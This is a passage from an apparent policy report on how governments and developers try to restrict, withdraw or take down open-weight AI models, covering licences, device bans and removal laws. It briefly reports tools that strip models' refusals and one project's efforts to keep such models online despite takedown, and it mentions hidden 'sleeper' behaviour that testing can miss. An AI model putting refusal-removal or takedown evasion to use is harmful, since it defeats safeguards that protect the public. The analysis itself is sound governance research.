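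Mulcaire was probably right on the last point, because American courts firmly refuse to collect foreign penalties. Every term in the condition favours defiance. The chance of collection is close to zero, Clearview has no European business to lose, and complying would be expensive because the company would have to work out which of its billions of faces belong to Europeans. American law has had more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States.

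In Britain, Clearview appealed against its fine. A tribunal set the fine aside in October 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 7 October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape UK data protection law by working for foreign governments, and that Clearview's collection of facial images was related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

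The regulator thus established its power to make rules for Clearview, but this did not make the £7.5 million fine any easier to collect in New York.

Some of Clearview's opponents have therefore pursued the people who run it. In September 2024 the chair of the Dutch authority, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally, on the basis that they knew about the violations and could have stopped them. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Neither effort is known to have led to a penalty.

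Criminal charges against managers could have some effect, because managers may need to travel even if their company keeps its money out of a foreign regulator's reach. A manager facing charges in Austria might have to give up visiting much of Europe, even if the company loses nothing. But a government might hesitate to take such a severe step against the staff of an AI laboratory with powerful allies at home, and the charges would change little for a manager who has no wish to visit Europe.

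### Bans on government devices

A government can control what its employees install even when it cannot control the foreign developer. In 2025, many governments restricted their employees' use of DeepSeek. The Pentagon began blocking the chatbot on its unclassified network on 28 January, after finding that staff had been using it for about two days. Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium, the Czech Republic and several South Korean ministries were among those that restricted it on official devices or systems. On 11 February, Virginia's governor signed an order, *EO 46*, that gave people with government-issued devices until the next day to delete the app.

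None of these measures required DeepSeek to cooperate or recognize the government's authority, because the government owns the devices and can discipline staff who disobey. Such bans can also cover downloaded weights, which the privacy orders could not. The University of Idaho, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, prohibited DeepSeek's open-weight models on devices owned by the department. This was one of the few measures from that period that expressly applied to copies running locally.

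The US government extended its bans in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security published an order to civilian federal agencies. The agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, according to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) adds that the order covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order is based on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing. An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would stop it from carrying out a critical function.

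Homeland Security had issued the order months before publishing it. Johnson dates the letter to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny found a release date of 24 July on the order itself. Agencies had 60 days from issue to request an exception. If the 60 days ran from the later date, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. A supplier that learned of the order only from that notice would have been too late to ask its customer to request an exception.

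Most of the reasons in the order concern data reaching servers in China, which does not happen when an agency runs the weights itself. Another reason, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", could also apply to a local copy.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the third-party products will be difficult to find. An agency can search its computers for an app called DeepSeek, but it cannot easily tell whether a supplier's document-search tool runs on a retrained version of R1 under another name. The supplier may also have bought the model from someone else. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model, according to a Stanford analysis cited by Christakis and Raj.

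The order has no direct effect outside government. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

### The House proposal on federal contractors

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on those private users, which The Record covered that month in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They consider the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work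 and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models to replace them.

The proposal would extend the government's power as a customer to companies it does not own. For a contractor, *V* would be its federal contracts, which may be worth far more than the savings from a cheap model. A large defence supplier would probably comply at once, but a start-up with no government customers could ignore the rule.

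The main argument for the device bans is weaker here, because a bank or contractor that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China. The chairs could answer that the weights themselves are unsafe, and the US tests of DeepSeek's models support that claim on jailbreaking. But those tests covered only one developer, and they would justify a security standard for every model at least as well as a ban based on nationality. Contractors would also lose the low prices that attracted them to Chinese models, and they would pass some of that cost on to the government in higher bids.

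Enforcement would be harder with contractors than on government devices, because officials would have to rely largely on what the companies say about their software. A company could keep a Chinese model for its commercial customers and promise to use another for federal work. To check that promise, officials would have to trace which model handled which task, and retrained and renamed weights have no reliable label showing their origin.

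## Open-weight models whose developers tried to take them back

Developers sometimes choose to withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Meta tried to contain LLaMA after its weights leaked in 2023. In 2024 Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 hours after publishing it, and Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. People kept downloading all three from other sources. Most model licences would have been little help, because they give a developer no right to stop a user who follows the terms.

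### Meta's notices over the leaked LLaMA weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. Within about a week, someone had posted a torrent on the forum 4chan. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to remove them.

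Meta could still send copyright notices to websites that helped people find copies. On 20 March a contractor sent GitHub one against llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the weights. Meta (2023) alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

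In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, osanseviero announced that Meta had made a similar request against a page offering LLaMA, and asked Meta and the page's owner to comment publicly.

An American company can easily send notices to both websites, and GitHub complied quickly. But the notices did not affect the torrent or the files people had already saved. In 2025 a Hugging Face account called huggyllama was still offering converted copies of the first LLaMA. By then Meta had less reason to care, because since July 2023 it had been giving the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted the licence.

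### WizardLM-2, withdrawn within hours

A team of Microsoft researchers in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a set of language models, on 15 April 2024 and deleted them a few hours later, although nobody had shown that they were dangerous. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that the team had forgotten the required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or harmful text. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve models before publication, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

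Within a few hours, several people had downloaded the WizardLM-2 weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also put the largest model online for its customers. It kept the model available after Microsoft withdrew it, ran its own tests and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

On 26 April, in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, ethanc8 (2024) listed places to find copies and asked anyone with the files on a hard disk to upload them. The list came with a warning that nobody had checked the copies against the originals. Microsoft had removed the official files, which made checking harder, so a new user would have had trouble telling whether someone had altered a copy.

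Microsoft pulled WizardLM-2 7B because it had not tested the model for harmful output. Two years later, in June 2026, Featherless AI was still selling access to a copy that a user had openly modified to refuse fewer requests, listed as *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024).

The people who shared these copies had permission, because WizardLM's release post had put two of the three models under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, and the third under Meta's Llama 2 licence. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses the episode as an example of how open-source licensing cannot undo a release, since Microsoft could delete its page but not retract the Apache licence.

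### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway deleted it

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, had been public for almost two years when Runway, a company that makes AI video and image tools, removed it. In July 2024 the original page, RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, had more than 11,000 likes on Hugging Face, and many other projects depended on it. Runway deleted the page in August, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai's warning to other users in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*. Runway is not known to have explained why.

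By 7 September a community account had uploaded the same model under a nearly identical name. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for that copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Each figure covers about a month and includes automated downloads, so it does not measure the number of users. The decline may only reflect the model's age. Even so, a copy that Runway did not control was in heavy use more than a year after the deletion.

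The deletion caused some disruption because much software fetches a model from a fixed address. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had published an image project with code samples that pointed to Runway's page. CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed a two-line fix in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*.

Another user wanted to accept the licence but could not because the page for doing so was gone. On a Hugging Face forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access and received a link to the community copy. At least two other people made their own copies. In *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, flishh tells visitors that the copy has no connection with Runway, and in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, ZXC172 calls the upload archival.

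Neither Microsoft nor Runway is known to have asked Hugging Face to remove the new uploads. Their cases are good evidence that deleting a page does not end a model's use, but weak evidence about how much a determined developer could achieve. Meta tried harder, and it had an advantage because the first LLaMA had leaked. Most people who held the weights in March 2023 had never received permission to use them, unlike those who downloaded WizardLM-2 from Microsoft's page.

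### What each licence lets a developer demand

Meta may terminate the Llama licence if a user breaches any of its terms. The user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, notes that the licence does not specify whether a user gets time to correct a breach before termination.

ConductAtlas also reads the deletion duty as covering models users have built from Llama. The licence text reproduced by CrowdStrike gives users ownership of their own modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. This offers little protection, because a retrained model still consists largely of Meta's work, and a company that had to delete Meta's part would have little left to run.

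None of this applies to a user who has done nothing wrong. The closest thing Meta has to a way of acting against such a user is its acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates by linking to a web page. Meta moved that page in August 2026 without changing the rules (ConductAtlas, 2026). It is unclear whether stricter rules at the same address would bind people who had accepted the old ones.

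Meta can more safely put new restrictions in the licence for its next model. For example, it withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but Europeans who already had Llama 3 kept their rights to it. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* cites the EU restriction as a reason not to call Llama 4 open source.

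Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, one of the "responsible AI licences" that allow free use except for listed harmful purposes. The licensor reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". This right applies only to users who break the terms, and the licensor would need some technical means of using it, because an ordinary file of weights has no connection to its developer.

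The same clause requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". A developer could publish a safer version and ask all users to switch, but a user whose product worked worse with it could argue that switching goes beyond reasonable efforts. If the developer simply deletes the model, as Runway did, users have no newer version to switch to, and the licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable.

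Permissive licences give a developer even less power to revoke a model. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable too, and Gagnon and colleagues note that its patent permission ends only if the user sues, claiming that the licensed material infringes the user's own patents. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, does not mention revocation. A developer might argue that it can withdraw a free permission with no stated duration. A company that had built a product on the model would answer that it had relied on the permission, and it would have a good chance of winning.

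| Licence | What the developer can demand after a breach | What it can demand from a user who has kept to the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | An end to use, and deletion | Nothing explicit |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | An end to the prohibited use, by remote restriction if possible | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
| Apache 2.0 | Compliance with conditions on copying, such as keeping notices | Nothing |
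| MIT | Compliance with the duty to keep the licence notice | Nothing explicit, though the licence does not promise to be irrevocable |

Most popular models use the last two kinds. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found permissive licences on 61.4% and customised licences with rules on use, such as Llama's, on 17.8%. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2%, overlapping with the permissive group. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the model pages do not mention it and the licence is usually Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache does not allow for such a policy, because it grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing the model on.

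*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from unrestricted ones. Meta has since moved to a less restrictive licence. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company returned to open weights in August 2026 with a model called Muse Glimmer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the Llama terms. Under the new licence, Meta gives up the contractual right to order a misuser to delete the model.

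That right was hard to use anyway, because a developer has to learn of a breach before it can terminate a licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Software that scans a company's code can find a licensed model but may not reveal what the company uses it for. Courts have not properly tested these licences either. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that they can give developers a "false sense of security".

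### Whether copyright protects the weights

All of these licences are based on the assumption that the developer owns something it can license. For ordinary software, that is the copyright in the code, which people write. Chae and colleagues doubt that weights can be copyrighted, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically. They acknowledge that there is no settled precedent.

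A developer can reply that the weights express its engineers' choices of training data, network design and training method. This argument has some force, but nobody chose or could have predicted any particular weight. Meta asserted copyright in its 2023 notice without having to prove it. The owner of llama-dl could have contested the removal with a counter notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that GitHub then restores the content in 10 to 14 days unless the claimant sues. A lawsuit might have produced a ruling, but no such ruling is known.

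Whether copyright protects the weights matters most for people who receive a model second-hand. Suppose a developer gives weights to Alice, who clicks to accept a licence forbidding military use. Alice uploads them to another website, and Bob downloads them without seeing any terms. If copyright protects the weights, Bob needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer can sue him even though they have never dealt with each other. If copyright doesn't protect them, the licence is only a contract between the developer and Alice. The developer can claim damages from her, but Bob keeps the model.

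Many people are in roughly Bob's position, including everyone who got WizardLM-2 or Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a copy after the original was deleted. A forum directed at least one person to a copy after they had been trying to accept the licence.

The terms also tend to disappear as people modify models and publish the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced this on Hugging Face. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or a version of it, to include the agreement and its limits on use. Yet when the licence label changed on a model derived from Gemma, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI also say, in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), that restrictions do not reliably survive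 when people upload modified versions.

Even a correct licence label may be incomplete. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other companies' models on R1's answers. According to Chae and colleagues, these models carry both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the terms of the original model. A business that used a Llama-based one and noticed only the MIT licence could be subject to Meta's termination clause without knowing it.

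Licence terms can influence whether a website hosts a model, whether or not a court would enforce them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Hugging Face staff cited a restriction on political uses in the licence of an underlying project. A host can remove a model without deciding who owns the copyright, but the removal affects only its own website.

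### Replies based on contract and trade secrets

Developers have tried to write licences that bind Bob by contract. Under the Llama licence, using the model counts as accepting the terms, and anyone who distributes it must supply a copy of the agreement. OpenRAIL-M requires a distributor to include the use restrictions as enforceable terms in its own agreement with the next recipient. If every distributor complies, Bob receives the terms along with the weights and can hardly claim he didn't know about them.

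This works only while the terms accompany the file. US courts are sceptical of "browsewrap", terms that a website links to without requiring users to accept them. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which an appeals court refused to hold a customer to such terms. Bob's case is stronger still if the website showed him an Apache label. US courts have also dismissed some contract claims because they only duplicated what copyright law covers.

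Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It applies to people who acquire the information knowing, or having reason to know, that someone leaked it, even if they never agreed to any terms. In early March 2023, Meta could have argued that this law covered LLaMA, because it had screened applicants and anyone following the 4chan link had reason to suspect a leak. Its case would have weakened as the files spread, because information that is generally available is no longer secret. The case was arguably weak from the start, since Meta had sent the weights to many researchers.

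Trade secret law could not protect WizardLM-2 or Stable Diffusion 1.5, because their developers had published them. It is most useful when someone steals a hosted model, and it does not help a developer that publishes its weights and later regrets it.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's policy expressly prohibits military use, and the company said the army had no authorisation to use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation to show that licence terms are often hard to enforce. It concludes that governments should worry more about the availability of the weights than about the legal restrictions on them.

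Judged by the condition *pS* + *V* > *C*, a Chinese military institute has little reason to obey a termination notice. Meta could hardly collect damages from it, and because the institute already has the weights, Meta has almost nothing left to withhold.

The episode is an incomplete test of the licence. Meta is not known to have sued or formally demanded deletion, so we don't know whether a court would have helped it. It is also not publicly known whether the army ever put the tool into service. The case is better evidence about detection. The allegation became public because the researchers had described their work in a paper, and a military unit that wanted to hide its use of Llama would not have published one.

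Meta has had more success with people who depend on American websites. In May 2026 a firm acting for Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing a model's refusals. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises a Reddit post, says that the project took down all its Llama-based models. Heretic then set up a copy of its code on a German site and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. Other people's copies of the same models were unaffected.

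### A proposal for licences that a developer could revoke

In 2024, Gagnon and colleagues proposed closing the gap that WizardLM-2 exposed by adding a clause to existing open-source licences. They would mark the resulting licences with an "M" for "modifiable", as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0. The developer could then require all users to stop using the model, update to a new version, or accept new limits on its use.

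The proposal lets the developer use this power only in good faith, and only to correct a shortcoming in the model, avoid legal liability or prevent harm to society. The developer must treat all users in the same position alike, so it cannot single out a competitor or someone who is suing it. It also cannot use the clause to start charging. Anyone who has passed the model on must pass on the notice, and users should get time to adapt.

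In one of the paper's examples, a developer releases a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. It then learns that others are using the model for mass surveillance based on the way people walk. It could forbid that use for everyone, and if the potential abuses proved too many, it could revoke the licence altogether. Users would have 30 days to comply. The draft clauses at the end of the paper omit this grace period, so a developer that copied them unchanged could require users to stop immediately.

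The case for such licences is that nobody can foresee every use or defect before release. Gagnon and colleagues mention "sleeper" behaviour, which appears only under certain conditions and which safety testing can miss. They also point out that a developer may be liable for a model it can no longer withdraw, since some jurisdictions do not enforce the disclaimers in open-source licences. A developer that could revoke a model might publish one it would otherwise keep to itself.

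An obvious objection from users is that they could no longer rely on what they build. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may freely run, change and share, says these freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". An M-licence is designed to be revocable even if the user has done nothing wrong.

Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would stay away, but argue that replacing a language model is becoming easier because many businesses already design their products to work with several. Elsewhere they concede that switching to another model has "high impacts", because the user has to test and adjust the replacement.

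The strength of the objection depends largely on that cost. If a company expects a 5% chance of revocation each year, the chance over four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If replacing the model would cost €100,000, the expected loss is €18,500, which many companies would accept in return for a free model. A medical device maker that had to repeat its safety approval at a cost of €10m would face an expected loss of €1.85m, and would probably choose a model under ordinary Apache terms.

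Good faith is also a less reliable protection than it may appear. A developer may revoke to avoid liability, so a government could threaten it with penalties unless it revoked. If Commerce had sent its June 2026 letter to the developer of a model under an M-licence, the developer could have ended the legal rights of every user, including a hospital in Lyon that Commerce had no power to order. A government might see that as an advantage, but it would give foreign users a strong reason to avoid American M-licensed models.

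The hospital would still have a working copy. GitHub and Hugging Face store models with git, a system for sharing and tracking files that lets every user make an independent copy. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that git has no effective "kill switch". They suggest that users subscribe to a newsletter announcing changes, that hosting sites build automatic notifications, and that companies use scanning software to check their licences. But some copies would have passed through abandoned projects, where nobody would forward the notice.

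These measures would mainly affect companies that check their licences. They could help a good deal when a model has a hidden defect, because most users would want to know about it and would have no reason to resist. They would do much less to stop the mass surveillance in the paper's example, because an agency engaged in it could keep its copy and ignore the notice. The doubt over copyright would also apply to an M-licence, which might not bind someone who downloaded a copy relabelled as plain MIT. To stop those copies from running, a developer would need to add a technical lock, such as encrypted weights, before release.

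No leading developer appears to have adopted an M-licence. A developer that did would compete with Qwen, DeepSeek and now Meta, all of which offer capable models on terms they have no clear right to revoke.

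## Takedown regimes: what removal notices can and cannot reach

A takedown request asks an intermediary, such as a file-hosting site, to remove something a user has posted. Websites remove a great deal of material every day in response to these requests, usually without a court order. Hosts usually comply if the law can reach their money and a single file matters little to them. A host abroad that wants to keep the material can refuse, as the British regulator Ofcom found with the American forum 4chan. Model weights are even harder to control, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working after the host removes the file.

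### How the US copyright procedure works

Congress created the procedure in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It feared that lawsuits over users' uploads could cripple internet companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. The Act therefore gives hosts a "safe harbour". As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, a qualifying host owes no money for its users' infringements, and in exchange it removes infringing material promptly. The procedure has four steps:

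1. The copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing file, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The host removes the file "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it. The Act sets no limit in hours or days.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
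4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner. Unless the owner sues, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days.

A host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its safe harbour. The copyright owner would still have to sue and prove infringement, but a court can then award up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If a host sees a 2% chance that keeping a file will cost it $30,000, its expected loss is $600, while the file may earn it a few cents. *Does a DMCA takedown mean the material taken down was infringing?* notes that a host can avoid the risk of damages by following the procedure, whether or not it would have been liable. The host therefore has little reason to examine the claim.

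This makes wrongful removals likely. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from 108 million requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4% named material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. GitHub decided the complaint was wrong and restored the program about three weeks later, but few hosts do that much legal work for one user's project.

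Copyright owners can send DMCA takedown notices for model files, as Meta did for the leaked LLaMA weights, but the notices are valid only if copyright protects the weights. A regulator that considers a model dangerous cannot use this procedure because it does not own the copyright. US law has no general notice procedure for dangerous software, and hosts are largely immune from liability for what their users post, so an American repository that keeps a dangerous model online faces little legal risk unless a specific law or order requires its removal.

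### Removal within 48 hours, or within one

Two newer laws set much shorter deadlines. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The EU's regulation on terrorist content, in force since June 2022, gives hosts one hour to remove content after a national authority orders it.

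| Law | Who starts the removal | Deadline | Largest penalty | How the poster can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright procedure | Copyright owner | "Expeditiously" | Up to $150,000 per work, if a court finds wilful infringement | Counter-notice |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | No procedure in the Act |
| EU terrorist-content regulation | A national authority | One hour | 4% of worldwide turnover, for persistent failures | Complaint to the host, or a court challenge |

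Hosts appear to meet the one-hour deadline in most cases. In a 2024 report, the European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023 and found that most had led to prompt removal. The orders were few, and each came from an authority that had already examined the material. A similar deadline could be much harder to meet if the requests came from the public.

Officials also make mistakes. In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco, reported that a French police unit had wrongly identified more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including scholarly articles and American government broadcasts. The police had sent requests, which the library could refuse, but under the later regulation a host that receives a removal order has an hour to comply and can challenge it afterwards.

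There is still little published evidence on compliance with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 sites offering "nudify" tools, which alter a photograph to make the person look naked. The Act's incentives favour removal, because a platform risks a penalty for wrongly keeping an image but almost nothing for wrongly removing one. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that platforms following the process are protected even if the material they remove turns out to be lawful. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal duty may cover more material than the Act's criminal offences do.

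A one-hour rule for models would be technically easy to obey, since deleting a page takes minutes. Deciding whether to remove a model would be harder, because an official can usually recognise a beheading video by watching it but may need weeks of testing to learn what a model can do.

### Orders that claim to apply worldwide

A national removal order loses much of its value if people can find the same material on a foreign version of the site. Regulators and courts have therefore tried to make hosts remove material everywhere.

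In 2015 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" to all versions of its search engine. Google removed links only from its European versions, and the CNIL fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal across the EU but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions. The court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

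Nine days later, the same court went further in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The court held that EU law allows a national court to order the removal of identical posts, and of posts with essentially the same meaning, as long as the host does not have to assess each one independently. EU law also allows such an order to apply worldwide, within the limits of international law, which the court did not specify.

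*Google v Equustek* shows what happens when courts in different countries disagree about a removal order. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and continued selling online. Google removed 345 web pages from its Canadian results, but Datalink moved its sales to new pages. A Canadian judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in June 2017.

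In November 2017, a federal court in California ruled at Google's request that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. The judge relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Google then cited this ruling when it asked the British Columbia court to lift the order. The court refused in April 2018 because the American ruling did not show that obeying the order would make Google break US law. Google therefore remained bound in Canada, where it has offices and money.

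The strength of a worldwide order against an intermediary therefore depends on how much power the issuing court has over that intermediary. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris. If a French court ordered it to remove a model everywhere, an American ruling might protect its American assets, but the company would still have to consider its French ones. A repository with no presence in France could ignore the same order.

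### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American forum where users post anonymously. It told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them in the UK, according to the ruling quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). Ofcom considered this enough to bring the site under the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

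In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment and received no answer. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties that followed. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the company £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 a day, which eventually came to £6,000. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to introduce age checks. It also threatened further penalties totalling £800 a day until 1 June if 4chan changed nothing, which could have added £48,000. According to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*, 4chan responded to the new fine with a picture of a hamster. It had not paid the earlier fines.

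4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is immune from such lawsuits. He wrote that the forums were trying to use the courts as a "sword" against the regulator, when they could have used them only to defend themselves. Curcio (2026) notes in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Contreras did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines.

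Ofcom won the case but gained little from it. If it tried to collect in the United States, 4chan could use the same arguments as a defence. The judge remarked that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. On 20 October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, treats this as an admission of defeat. Dawes spoke conditionally, but it is difficult to see how Ofcom could collect.

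Most other fined companies have not paid either. By early October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total, according to a letter to a House of Lords committee from Ofcom's online safety director (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Most of the services Ofcom had investigated were small and based abroad, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often.

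Payment is a poor measure of obedience, though. Of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing, according to a press report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). One pornography provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September. Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. Byrne is an interested party, and the count may leave out companies that quietly ignored Ofcom's letters, but it suggests that open defiance is rare.

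Ofcom can also ask a British court to make payment companies, advertisers and internet providers stop serving a site. This avoids foreign courts, because those companies operate in Britain. Griffiths says Ofcom can begin the process only while the site is still breaching its duties, so an unpaid fine alone is not enough. Ofcom wants that changed, and it wants clearer rules on orders that extend automatically to new copies of a blocked site. 4chan was still refusing to comply in October, but Byrne wrote as though a block was only a possibility and said the company had already accepted that consequence.

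Ofcom's chance of collecting a fine from 4chan (*p* in the condition *pS* + *V* > *C*) is close to zero, and the company seems willing to lose its British users. Ofcom can still get most of what it wants by having the site blocked in Britain. A block would do less to stop people using an open-weight model, because someone who gets around it once can download the file, keep it and pass it on.

### The rules at model repositories

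According to Tse and colleagues, websites that distribute models are one of the main remaining places to control access after an open-weight release. They name Hugging Face, GitHub and Alibaba's Chinese repository ModelScope as places where outsiders can inspect models. Each follows its own rules and the laws of the countries where it operates.

Hugging Face accepts copyright notices and has a content policy that covers material such as malware, harassment and sexual content involving children. Users can report a model, and staff can ask its owner for changes, restrict access or disable it. In June 2022 Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, and then stopped all downloads. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies continued to circulate.

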